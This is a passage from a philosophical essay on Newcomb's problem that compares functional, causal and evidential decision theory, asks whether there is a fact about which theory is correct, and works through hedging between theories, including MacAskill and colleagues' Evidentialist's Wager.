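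A supporter of FDT might cite one-boxing as an intuition that was later justified. People have felt drawn to it since 1969, and in 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares stated a reason for it that many of them had been unable to give. But this counts as a success only if subjunctive dependence is a good reason to one-box, which two-boxers deny. We would have to settle that dispute before we could say whose intuitions have the better record.

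Disagreement weakens the evidence further. Carlsmith calls it "totally crazy" to defect against a perfect copy, while Schwarz calls FDT's advice to cooperate with a twin "insane". Both have thought about such problems for years, yet at least one of them holds a very strong verdict that doesn't reflect the balance of reasons. Schwarz admits that in a similar case, involving blackmail, neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

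DiGiovanni holds that intuitions about reasons don't need a track record, because they express what we find compelling and don't predict anything. But people disagree about reasons too. If a causalist may rely on "don't manage the news" because it seems compelling to her, a one-boxer may rely on her own reason in the same way. DiGiovanni's method gives them something more specific to argue about, but it doesn't settle which of them is right.

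### "Don't manage the news" against "my twin does what I do"

Carlsmith tries to weaken the first of these reasons without relying on a verdict. Managing the news seems foolish because the news is already fixed. But if determinism is true, the future is fixed too, and we just don't know what it is. Someone who wants a sandwich can still make one, and in doing so she learns that she was always going to have it. Carlsmith asks why this way of thinking should apply only to things she causes. If she has a copy light-years away, she can decide what appears on the copy's whiteboard by writing on her own.

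A causalist can answer that the sandwich exists *because* she made it. Schwarz makes a similar point against the philosopher Cian Dorr, who argues that in a deterministic world the distant past would have been different if we had acted differently. Even if Dorr is right, Schwarz says, someone who lowered her hand would not have brought about the good state of the world 10,000 years ago, and we couldn't praise her for it. So the two sides now disagree about whether an agent has to bring something about to get credit for it. If they try to settle this by asking whether the twin would have defected had she defected, they must again choose between the ordinary reading of the counterfactual and FDT's.

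One person can still make progress by varying the case to find out why she cooperates. Suppose the copying process is slightly faulty, so that her twin makes the same choice 95% of the time and the match is no longer logically guaranteed. If she would now defect, the guarantee was her reason. If she would still cooperate, as Carlsmith would, her reason must be something weaker, such as the similarity of their thinking or the bare correlation. If it is the correlation, she has to explain why she would smoke, perhaps with the tickle defence.

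DiGiovanni leaves open whether he would accept managing the news. He might, if he can't make sense of the twin's logical guarantee without it and the independent case for EDT is strong enough. He would then lose his reason for smoking, even if smoking still seemed just as obviously right. That feeling would still count against EDT under the method of cases, but under his own method it would at most prompt him to look for another reason to smoke.

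## Is there a fact about which theory is correct?

After LessWrong readers explained the two kinds of counterfactual to Achmiz, he asked why anyone should treat them as rivals. When we ask what would happen if a chooser took both boxes, we could be imagining a change in her act alone or a change in what her reasoning leads to. These seemed to him to be separate questions that could have different answers. The commenter he was talking to agreed, but left it to others to say whether any puzzle remained.

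If Achmiz is right, the conflict Soares described may not need an arbiter, just as two people who give different distances to a town don't need one if one measures by road and the other in a straight line.

### Judging acts and judging people

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that the theories assess different things. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes something right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. The two can differ without competing. In chess, for example, a player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play badly if she thinks about nothing else, so she follows rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out too early.

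MacAskill thinks CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts. As he reads Yudkowsky and Soares, they mostly ask which procedure would get someone the most utility over her life, and they call an act right if it conforms to that procedure. He concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as the other two.

MacAskill would rather keep CDT and apply it to everything we might want to assess, including acts, dispositions and rules. On this "global" version of CDT, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Being a cooperator helps if, for example, other people can tell what sort of person you are. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition to cooperate is rational and only the act it leads to is irrational.

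In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reaches a similar view by considering how FDT evaluates refusing to pay a blackmailer. FDT favours refusing because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. So refusing looks good mostly because of situations in which nobody blackmails the chooser and she has nothing to refuse. But to work out what would happen if she refused, we have to imagine her refusing. Schwarz concludes that FDT instead evaluates what would happen if FDT *recommended* refusing.

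Defenders of FDT also count it in the theory's favor that its followers are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks that judging a theory this way amounts to asking what rule an engineer should build into an agent that has to get by for a whole lifetime. FDT doesn't quite answer that question either, because a chooser using it imagines different advice going to everyone who follows FDT, including the chooser's father, while the engineer is designing only one agent.

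An engineer could also keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. Suppose each twin in the prisoner's dilemma values the other's money as much as her own. If her twin cooperates, the pair get $2,000,000 when she cooperates and $1,001,000 when she defects. If her twin defects, they get $1,001,000 when she cooperates and $2,000 when she defects. Cooperating earns the pair $999,000 more either way, so a follower of CDT cooperates. Schwarz would build such an agent for a world like ours. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like that practically never arise.

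### Do the theories still give rival advice?

Ben Garfinkel set out MacAskill's distinction in symbols. He used R_CDT for CDT as a criterion of rational acts, and P_CDT for the procedure of always choosing such acts. He thought philosophers were mostly debating claims like R_CDT, while LessWrong's writers mostly had procedures like P_CDT in mind. The supporter of FDT who argued with him about No Self-Effacement on the Effective Altruism Forum denied that he was answering a different question.

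The FDT supporter replied that the researchers behind FDT also cared mainly about the criterion. He said the theory is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it is about which choices to make, not the mental steps that lead to them. Philosophers discuss procedures too, he said, as Joyce and Arntzenius did when they had the traveller in Damascus deliberate until her answer stopped changing. He added that if someone learned to copy people's minds tomorrow, followers of CDT would defect against their own copies, so the disagreement would have obvious practical results.

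MacAskill is right that the theories give rival advice, for example about whether to leave the $1,000 behind in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He mentions rule consequentialism, which judges an act by whether it conforms to the set of rules with the best consequences. It still competes with act consequentialism, which says the right act is the one with the best consequences, because the two can disagree about what to do. So the distinction between judging acts and judging decision procedures would end the dispute only if defenders of functional decision theory stopped recommending acts.

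### What to build, and what will happen

Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the AI research institute MIRI, answered a question on the same forum in 2019 about why academic experts were so sceptical of theories like FDT. He found MacAskill's and Schwarz's criticisms unpersuasive, but disagreeing with experts bothered him. He had been partly reassured by the view of another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano. According to Shlegeris, Christiano thought that the two sides disagreed mostly about which questions decision theory should answer, and that updateless theories were obviously better suited to building AI than CDT or EDT.

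Shlegeris wondered whether this was too charitable to the philosophers. Garfinkel answered that he was sympathetic to CDT but didn't think anyone should build AI systems that always act as CDT recommends. He knew a few other people who favoured CDT, and as far as he knew none of them wanted to build such systems, though he admitted the sample was small.

What is rational for someone at the boxes is a different question from what rule to install in a chooser who will meet predictors later, and from what a particular chooser will do. Followers of CDT and FDT largely agree about the rule, provided the designer installs it before any predictions. They can also agree about what people will do, which we learn by watching them. In *Realism and Rationality* (2019), Garfinkel doubts that learning which acts are rational would help a designer predict which AI systems will cause disasters. Predicting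 this way would mean deriving an "is" from an "ought".

But even someone who only wants to build a successful decision-maker has to pick a counterfactual to judge success by. In Garfinkel's example, two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. If only one of them had been written to defect, it would have got $1,001,000, but if both had, each would have got $1,000. We can't say whether a program that defects performs better until we know which of these cases we are supposed to imagine.

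### Banning the word "rational"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether people disagree only about a word. We ask them to state their disagreement without using the word. If they can't, the dispute is probably verbal.

A critic of FDT wrote on LessWrong that everyone knows one-boxers are better off on average, but that decision theory is about what is rational. A commenter asked him to say what he was trying to achieve without using the word "rational". If FDT would make the commenter better off, and CDT would only let him write in his diary how rational he was, the commenter thought FDT was the clear winner. But "would make me better off" is a counterfactual, and a two-boxer facing the boxes denies that taking only box B would make her better off, so the disagreement remains even without the word "rational".

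So we should ban "better off" too, along with "should" and "correct". Suppose a chooser is standing in front of the two boxes with two friends, a one-boxer and a two-boxer, who both want her to leave with as much money as possible. The friends agree that:

- both boxes together hold $1,000 more than B alone, whatever is in B
- 99% of people who take only B find the million, and 99% of people who take both find B empty
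- becoming a one-boxer before the prediction would have made B more likely to be full
- the contents of B stay the same if we imagine a change in her act alone, and probably change if we imagine a different output of her procedure.

They seem to have no facts left to argue about. Yet one advises her to take both boxes and the other to take only B, and she can't follow both pieces of advice. A traveller given the distances by road and by air doesn't have this problem, because she knows whether she is driving or flying.

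Different values might explain some of the disagreement between the theories, but not all of it. Another LessWrong commenter suggested that followers of FDT care equally about every copy of themselves, while followers of CDT care only about the copy they turn out to be. This fits the bomb case, where taking Left kills the person who sees the bomb but saves $100 for nearly everyone else who might have been in her place. But someone objected that it doesn't fit the twin case, because a follower of FDT can be completely indifferent to her twin and still cooperate to get her own million. The friends at the boxes want the same thing, so different values can't explain their different advice.

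Chalmers allowed for an exception to his test. Some words may be so basic that we can't restate a dispute without them, yet the dispute may still be real. The moral "ought" was one of his candidates. If the "should" of rational choice is another, the friends disagree about a fact that they can state only by using it. If it isn't, they agree on all the facts and differ only in what they would do. Which description is right depends on whether there are facts about what people should do.

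### One correct theory, or only what people endorse

Realists about rational choice think there is a fact about what the chooser should do, whether or not anyone can prove it. Anti-realists think there is no such fact, and on one common version of their view, there is only what each person endorses after reflection. Garfinkel points out that if anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct. He is puzzled by anti-realists who argue about which theory is correct, and compares them to an atheist who eagerly follows debates about which god is the true one.

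*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact about which theory is correct. It lists eight things we might mean when we call one theory better than another. For example, we might imagine a miracle that changes the chooser's act at the last moment but leaves the prediction as it was, in which case two-boxing earns $1,000 more. Or we might compare people who actually take one box with people who take both, in which case the one-boxers earn far more. According to the essay, once we have picked a meaning, there is nothing left to debate, because the definition settles which theory does best.

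Derek Parfit used the same kind of observation to argue *for* realism. In an example that Garfinkel retells, the devil makes an offer to a dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain. If the man accepts a year of torture, he gets a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure plus a lollipop. The expected pleasure exactly balances the torture, so the lollipop makes the offer's expected value very slightly positive. One theorist says he should accept for that reason. A more cautious theorist says he shouldn't, because he will almost certainly get only the torture. If "should" meant "has the highest expected value", the cautious theorist would be denying arithmetic that she accepts.

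One-boxers and two-boxers can accept all eight of the essay's definitions, agree on which theory wins under each, and still disagree about what to do. A realist infers that "should" doesn't mean any of the eight. An anti-realist infers that it has no definite meaning here, because people learned to use the word in ordinary choices, where all eight meanings usually lead to the same choice.

Parfit's *On What Matters* and David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* defend realism. Allan Gibbard, whose paper with Harper did much to establish CDT, rejected realism. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argued that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it, not to describe a fact about the act. So a person can help develop and defend a decision theory without being a realist.

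One can also doubt that causation is objective, rather than doubting that "should" is. Price (2011) uses Newcomb problems to motivate a modest subjectivism about causation, modelled on a remark of Lewis's about chance. If what counts as a cause depends partly on the deliberator's point of view, a two-boxer can't treat "my choice doesn't cause what is in box B" as a plain fact that the one-boxer has overlooked.

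Under realism, the two camps disagree about a fact, but they still have only arguments and intuitions for finding out which of them is right. Garfinkel thinks this is realism's weakest point. He cites Sharon Street's argument that natural selection didn't favour people for having accurate intuitions about what they should do, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if their intuitions were accurate. He knows of no convincing reply. If Street is right, there could be a fact about Newcomb's problem that nobody will ever have good reason to believe.

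Anti-realists can say more about how someone might settle the question for herself. The FDT supporter on the forum asked what could make "Don't Make Things Worse" correct. We find out how many protons a carbon atom has by looking at the world, and whether a pawn can move backwards by looking at the rules of chess. If the principle is instead just something people care about, we have to look at what they care about. He was willing to consider this, but he doubted that anyone cares enough about feeling in control to give up other things of great value for it.

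Argument still matters on this view, because someone can learn from it that she cares about a principle less than she thought. But Soares's arbiter would be each person's own reflection, and two people who reflected as carefully as possible might endorse different theories without either being mistaken. Garfinkel adds that an anti-realist can't strictly be uncertain which theory is correct, since she thinks none of them is.

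### Can both theories be right?

A commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that "should" might be like "north". For most purposes, the direction a compass points is the same as the direction of the geographic North Pole. In Greenland the two differ, and there is no point in asking which is *really* north. Similarly, "should" might stand for several things that usually coincide but differ in Newcomb's problem.

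Garfinkel thought it was often more natural to give up an assumption about a thing than to deny that the thing exists. If we think a politician is both incompetent and successfully carrying out an evil plan, and then notice the conflict, we decide that he is less incompetent than we thought, not that he doesn't exist. The commenter replied that we have other evidence that the politician exists, but no evidence for a single correct criterion of rational choice apart from the properties we hoped it would have. This is a good reply, although a realist will say that the evidence is our sense, whenever we face a hard decision, that some answers are better than others.

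Adam Bales develops a view of this kind for CDT and EDT in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018). He argues that rational permissibility is indeterminate, and that each theory corresponds to one way of making it precise. The word "tall" is similar, since a man of medium height may count as tall on one precise definition and not on another.

On a standard treatment of vague words, a sentence is true if it is true however we make the words precise. If "permissible" is vague in this way, and CDT and EDT are the ways of making it precise, then any act that both theories permit is permissible. In Newcomb's problem, CDT permits only two-boxing and EDT permits only one-boxing. It would then be true that exactly one of the two acts is permissible, but neither "two-boxing is permissible" nor "one-boxing is permissible" would be true.

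That is little help to someone who has to choose. Enoch describes a law student deciding whether to switch to philosophy. She can find out how happy each career would make her, how much she would earn and how disappointed her father would be, and still have to ask what she should do. Someone at the boxes can ask the same thing after hearing that one precise version of "rational" favours taking both and another favours taking only B. Enoch adds that deliberating feels like trying to find the best answer, or at least a good one, rather than picking arbitrarily.

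A pluralist can agree that the chooser feels she needs an answer and still deny that there always is one. Where there isn't, the pluralist would say that the chooser may take either option or look for a way to hedge between the theories. But the pluralist can't tell her which of the two senses of "should" to act on, though we can in some other cases where the word has two senses.

Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, describes a case in which a chooser may take one of three closed boxes. She knows that the middle box contains $9, and that one of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other nothing. The $10 is in fact in the right-hand box. In one sense she should take that box, because it would get her the most. In another sense she should take the middle box, because each outer box is worth only $5 to her on average. She can act only on the second sense, since she doesn't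 know where the $10 is. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the chooser knows everything she needs to follow either CDT or EDT.

Spencer defends a different kind of pluralism, which doesn't leave the chooser with two answers. He thinks different quantities make an act rational on different occasions, depending on which is the best one that can guide the chooser at the time. Part of his argument uses the case of the white and black buttons, where pressing with the right hand pays an extra $5 but is much easier to predict. He thinks the chooser should use her left hand when both buttons work. If only the white button works, she can only choose which hand to press it with, and her right hand gets her $5 more wherever the money is, so Spencer thinks she must use her right hand.

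Removing the black button changes which hand she should use on the white one. A theory that scores each act without regard to the alternatives, as CDT and EDT do, cannot give both verdicts. Spencer takes this as a reason to look beyond theories of that kind. But the verdict about the single button is two-boxing in another form, and he says he is convinced that two-boxing is required. A follower of EDT uses her left hand whether or not the black button works, so she doesn't need a second quantity.

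## How should one choose while the dispute is open?

Someone facing the two boxes has to take one or both before philosophers agree, and she may be unsure which theory is right. Nozick, who had at first weakly favored taking both boxes, proposed in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that she use causal and evidential decision theory together.

### Adding the two values together

Nozick's rule is to work out an act's expected value twice, once under each theory, multiply each result by a weight, and add. He called the total the act's decision-value. If *w* is the weight on EDT and the two weights sum to 1,

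decision-value = w × (value under EDT) + (1 − w) × (value under CDT).

Nozick also wanted the sum to include a term for symbolic value. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, his 1991 Tanner Lectures, he argued that an act can have the value of what it symbolizes as well as the value of what it causes. For a dieter, eating one dessert can stand for eating all the desserts they have sworn off. The sums below leave this term out.

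According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick noted that even resolute two-boxers leave the transparent box behind if it holds only $1, and that all but the most diehard one-boxers take it if it holds $900,000. He inferred that nobody is completely confident in the argument for either choice.

A strict follower of CDT would still take both boxes if the smaller prize were only $1, because doing so would get her a dollar more. A strict follower of EDT would still take one box if the smaller prize were $900,000 and the predictor were right 99% of the time. By her calculation, one-boxing is worth $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $900,000 + 0.01 × $1,900,000 = $910,000.

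Someone who uses Nozick's rule switches in both directions. With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing is $979,000 better under EDT and two-boxing is $1,000 better under CDT. One-boxing therefore has the higher decision-value if

w × 979,000 > (1 − w) × 1,000,

which simplifies to w > 1,000 ÷ 980,000, or about 0.1%. With $900,000 in the box, one-boxing is only $80,000 better under EDT and two-boxing is $900,000 better under CDT, so *w* has to be above 900,000 ÷ 980,000, or about 92%. In general, the threshold is the sum in the transparent box divided by $980,000.

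| Sum in the transparent box | One-boxing's lead under EDT | Two-boxing's lead under CDT | One-box if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $979,999 | $1 | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $490,000 | $490,000 | $490,000 | 50% |
| $900,000 | $80,000 | $900,000 | 92% |

We should then be able to infer how much weight someone gives EDT from the sum at which she changes her mind. If she switches at $98,000, for instance, she gives it 10%.

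### Weights as degrees of confidence

Nozick thought both principles have real authority over us, and he used *w* to measure how much authority each has, not how uncertain we are. *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) starts from the same observation but treats the weights as credences, the probabilities the chooser gives to each theory being correct. MacAskill had worked this out in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014). The sum stays the same, but it is now an ordinary expected value, taken over theories instead of states of the world.

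MacAskill develops Nozick's observation with two cases, both with a perfect predictor. In the first, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds the means to save a million children if the predictor expected one-boxing. Two-boxing is better by a stick of gum according to CDT and worse by a million lives according to EDT, and MacAskill thinks it would clearly be wrong. In the second, the transparent box holds the means to save a million children, and the opaque box holds the means to save another million, plus a stick of gum, if the predictor expected one-boxing. One-boxing is now better by only a stick of gum according to EDT and worse by a million lives according to CDT, and MacAskill thinks we should clearly two-box.

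Suppose a chooser faces both cases at once. A follower of CDT takes all four boxes, and a follower of EDT takes only the two opaque ones. A hedger takes the opaque boxes and the transparent box that saves lives, and leaves the gum. If she is sure that either CDT or EDT is correct, she knows that her choice violates the correct theory. She is in the same position as Spencer's chooser, who takes the middle box knowing that one of the others holds more.

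MacAskill holds that someone who hedges between two decision theories is uncertain which one is correct. In one sense she should do what the correct theory recommends, and in another she should hedge, because she doesn't know which theory that is. On Nozick's view, which weights each theory's result and adds the two, her hedged choice is simply correct. MacAskill adds that Nozick can't explain why the weights have the values they do, or why we should add the results, whereas credences in the theories explain both.

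MacAskill also uses hedging to explain why verdicts on cases seem to conflict. He would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 and a 1% chance of a million, so he puts the stakes in Newcomb's problem at about 99 to 1 in EDT's favour. In the smoking lesion problem, he imagines that the smoker would accept up to about a 10% chance of really joining the high-risk group, which puts the stakes at only 10 to 1, and people side with CDT. He wouldn't press Egan's button at even a 1% risk of dying, so the stakes are above 99 to 1, and people side with EDT. He reverses the usual verdict on smoking by changing the stakes. In his version, the lesion makes people burst into flames on their 35th birthday, and a woman who turns 35 tomorrow has a slight whim to smoke. He thinks she shouldn't. If he is right, the verdicts people count for and against the theories partly reflect how high the stakes are in each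 case.

A fairer test would make the stakes equal for each theory. If the predictor is perfect, the transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $20 or nothing, then each theory favours its own option by $10. MacAskill, who used to call himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", feels almost no inclination to one-box in this case. The inclination starts only when the uncertain prize is about twenty times the certain one, which by his own rule corresponds to a credence in EDT of about 5%. He concludes that intuition favours CDT, though he tests only his own intuitions this way.

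### Doubts about the theories or doubts about the boxes

People might also switch because they doubt the story. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on what is in the opaque one. If they couldn't rule out that it did, they would have reason to take only the opaque box. They are hedging between causal structures, which requires only one decision theory.

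The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose a follower of CDT gives probability *c* to some trick by which her choice really does determine the contents of box B 99% of the time. If there is a trick, one-boxing causes her to get $979,000 more with the usual prizes, and otherwise it costs her $1,000. She one-boxes if

c × 979,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000,

which is the earlier inequality with *c* in place of *w*. A follower of CDT who is 0.2% suspicious of a trick will therefore switch at exactly the same sum as a hedger with a 0.2% weight on EDT.

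A one-boxer who switches at $900,000 may also doubt the set-up. EDT favours one-boxing at that sum only if the predictor is right more than 95% of the time, so she would switch if she trusted the predictor a little less than she was told to. Or she might switch because she dislikes risk, since two-boxing guarantees her $900,000 and one-boxing could leave her with nothing.

MacAskill anticipates this objection and says his intuitions are the same if we replace the gum with ten thousand lives. That rules out very faint suspicions of a trick, but a follower of CDT would still one-box in the altered case if she thought a trick was more than 1% likely, and a 1% doubt is small for a story about a perfect predictor. MacAskill and several coauthors later found that people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT, but both explanations predict that.

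MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), give two reasons to hedge that depend less on where people switch between one-boxing and two-boxing. Suppose the transparent box holds $980,000. EDT values both options at $990,000, while CDT favours two-boxing by $980,000. Someone who is 90% confident in EDT should surely still two-box, since neither theory counts it as a loss. If the transparent box is empty, CDT is indifferent and EDT favours one-boxing by $980,000, so someone who is 90% confident in CDT should one-box. Neither theory alone explains both verdicts.

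Their other reason involves a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct and costs $5. Under CDT, buying it and then two-boxing is worse than two-boxing straight away, and under EDT the same goes for one-boxing. Yet with lives at stake, an uncertain chooser would seem reckless not to buy the book.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill earlier used hedging to argue for CDT. In the Wager, he and his colleagues use it to argue that an altruist should act on EDT even if she thinks CDT is far more likely to be correct.

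A chooser who wants to save lives faces two boxes. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure, and the opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor expected her to take only that box (one-boxing). Under EDT, one-boxing saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average and two-boxing saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, so one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by one life. If her credence is 1% in EDT and 99% in CDT, weighting each advantage by her credence gives 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 for one-boxing and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for two-boxing, so she should take both boxes.

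But this leaves out other people. The universe is probably very large, and it probably contains many people who think as she does and will face similar choices. Under EDT, her one-boxing is evidence that they also one-box and save lives, which an altruist cares about too. Under CDT, these people don't change the sum because she has no effect on them.

Not many of them are needed. If *n* exact duplicates, counting herself, face the same boxes, one-boxing's weighted lead is 0.088n, which is more than 0.99 once *n* is above 11.25. Twelve are enough. If the others are only slightly like her, so that her one-boxing makes each of them just one percentage point more likely to one-box, each adds 0.088 lives to EDT's lead. That lead has to reach 99 lives to balance a 1% credence against a 99% one:

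8.8 + 0.088n = 99, so n = 1,025.

MacAskill and colleagues compare this with Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ more human lives. Bostrom's estimates are far larger if people settle other planets.

There might also be people who tend to do the opposite of whatever she does. If they exactly balanced the people who resemble her, the two options would be equally good according to EDT, and CDT would settle the choice. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If the contrary people were in the majority, EDT would recommend two-boxing, but the stakes would still be higher under EDT than under CDT. The Wager therefore supports following EDT, but it supports one-boxing only if the people who resemble her outnumber those who tend to do the opposite.

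"The Evidentialist's Wager" says that its argument works equally well for someone unsure whether to follow CDT or FDT. That is true when the other people are close copies of her. But a follower of FDT counts only people whose choices depend on the same decision procedure as hers, so the 1,025 people who slightly resemble her might not count at all.

### Putting the theories on one scale

To say that the stakes are higher under EDT, we have to measure both theories in the same units. Finding common units is a serious problem for people who are uncertain about ethics. For example, someone divided between a theory that requires killing one person to save five and one that forbids it has no obvious way to compare how much is at stake under each.

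MacAskill and colleagues think comparing value across theories is much easier when the theories are causal and evidential decision theory. These two disagree only about probabilities, so a life saved can count the same under both.

A causalist might object that this scale unfairly favors EDT, which now wins almost every conflict. They reply with a case in which EDT has the lower stakes. One of a chooser's boxes holds $10,000 for a charity, and the other may hold $20,000 for it. Her evil twin, who always chooses as she does, has boxes with half as much, and he spends every dollar he gets on undoing the charity's work. Under EDT, one-boxing's lead falls from $9,600 to $4,800, while under CDT, two-boxing's lead stays at $10,000.

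So the common scale doesn't favour EDT by definition. But they also think such cases are very rare, so an altruist who accepts their scale will hardly ever act on CDT when the theories conflict. She could avoid this by choosing a different scale, such as one on which each theory's preference between two options always counts as 1. She would then always follow the theory she found more probable, but she could no longer say that a million lives under one theory matter more than a stick of gum under the other, which was the main intuition in favour of hedging.

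### When a tiny credence decides

MacAskill and colleagues first argue for hedging when someone's credences in the two theories "aren't very different", but their worked example uses credences of 99% and 1%, which hardly fit that description. If the universe is infinite and contains endless copies of the chooser, the stakes under EDT grow without limit as we count more of it, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to support hedging.

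They need a special principle even to say that one infinite world is better than another. They compare acts by their expected value in larger and larger regions around the chooser. But this can make one-boxing better or worse depending on whether the people who resemble her live nearer than those who do the opposite, even if everyone's welfare is the same. They admit this drawback, and reply that theories that avoid it tend to be unable to compare most infinite worlds.

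Someone could escape by giving EDT zero credence, perhaps because it recommends paying when the letter about the scandal arrives. But CDT and FDT also recommend acts that many people find plainly wrong, and if one such verdict ruled a theory out, she would have none left. She could instead ignore very small credences, or limit how much high stakes can count. Parfit's cautious theorist, who would turn down the devil's offer, would probably approve. But either would be a rule about how to hedge, and people can disagree about that too.

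### Who decides how to hedge?

Under the rule known as My Favourite Theory, people should act on whichever theory they find most probable. Someone who gives this rule any credence is unsure whether to hedge between theories, so she seems to need another rule for that uncertainty, and then another for uncertainty about that rule. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

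MacAskill's thesis offers two replies to the objection. The first is that if it is arbitrary to consider uncertainty about theories but not about how to hedge, it is just as arbitrary to consider uncertainty about the weather but not about theories, as ordinary decision theory does. This seems right, but it shows only that ordinary decision theory faces the regress too, not how to solve it. The second reply is that the chooser can stop as soon as every rule she takes seriously recommends the same choice. Causal and evidential versions of hedging, for instance, almost always agree, since what someone does is hardly ever evidence about which theory is correct.

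Causal and evidential ways of hedging can still recommend different acts. MacAskill imagines that Sophie gives EDT 51% and thinks that what ordinary people like her do in Newcomb's problem is good evidence about which theory is right. One-boxing would save about 2 million lives under either theory. Two-boxing would save about 1 million under EDT and 3 million under CDT, because she expects both boxes to be full but would lose that confidence on learning that she had two-boxed. If she hedges in the causal way, she uses her present credences, so two-boxing scores 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million and she should one-box. If she hedges in the evidential way, she takes into account that two-boxing would raise her credence in CDT to 60%, so it scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million. She should then two-box, and she will foreseeably save fewer lives. MacAskill counts this against the argument that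 one-boxers get rich. It also shows that the dispute between CDT and EDT can recur over how to hedge between them.

The advice may never settle either. Suppose Sophie's confidence is split 18 to 5 between a risk-neutral and a risk-averse rule for hedging. The risk-neutral rule favours act A by 1 unit, and the risk-averse rule favours act B by 4. If she weighs the two rules in the risk-neutral way, A scores 18 and B scores 20, so B wins. If she weighs them in the risk-averse way, which here means taking the square root of each lead, A scores 18 and B scores 10, so A wins. Each rule now favours the other act, and this reversal repeats at every further level. MacAskill accepts that in such a case there is no fact about what it is most rational for her to do.

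### Whether hedging settles anything

As Garfinkel noted, an anti-realist can't be uncertain which theory is correct, so her weights can't be credences. She can still use Nozick's rule if she takes *w* to measure how much she cares about each kind of reason. The calculation is the same, but part of the case for the Wager no longer applies. MacAskill and colleagues argue that nobody should be nearly certain of CDT when well-informed experts accept EDT. But if *w* only measures what she cares about, the fact that other people care about something else gives her no reason to change it.

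Realists have their own difficulty with the word "should". People who are uncertain about ethics can say that they *morally* should follow the correct moral theory and *rationally* should hedge. But CDT and EDT are already theories of what one rationally should do, so someone hedging between them needs a third sense of "should". MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a utilitarian could treat causal and evidential utilitarianism as two moral theories, but they concede that this won't cover every case, and they leave the question open.

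People who hedge between decision theories can agree on what to do while disagreeing about which theory is correct. In Newcomb's problem, a hedger with 30% credence in EDT and one with 3% both take only box B when the transparent box holds $1,000. They choose differently only when it holds between $29,400 and $294,000. Similarly, MacAskill can argue without contradicting himself that CDT is probably correct and that an altruist should nearly always act on EDT.

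But the rule doesn't supply the weights, which people have to get from sources such as arguments, verdicts on cases or other people's opinions. The consistent follower of CDT whom Soares described gives EDT a weight of zero, so for her the rule gives the same answer as CDT. A person who is 99.95% sure of CDT also takes both boxes. If an argument for EDT lowers her confidence to 99.8%, she will take only one box, though she will still call herself a causalist.
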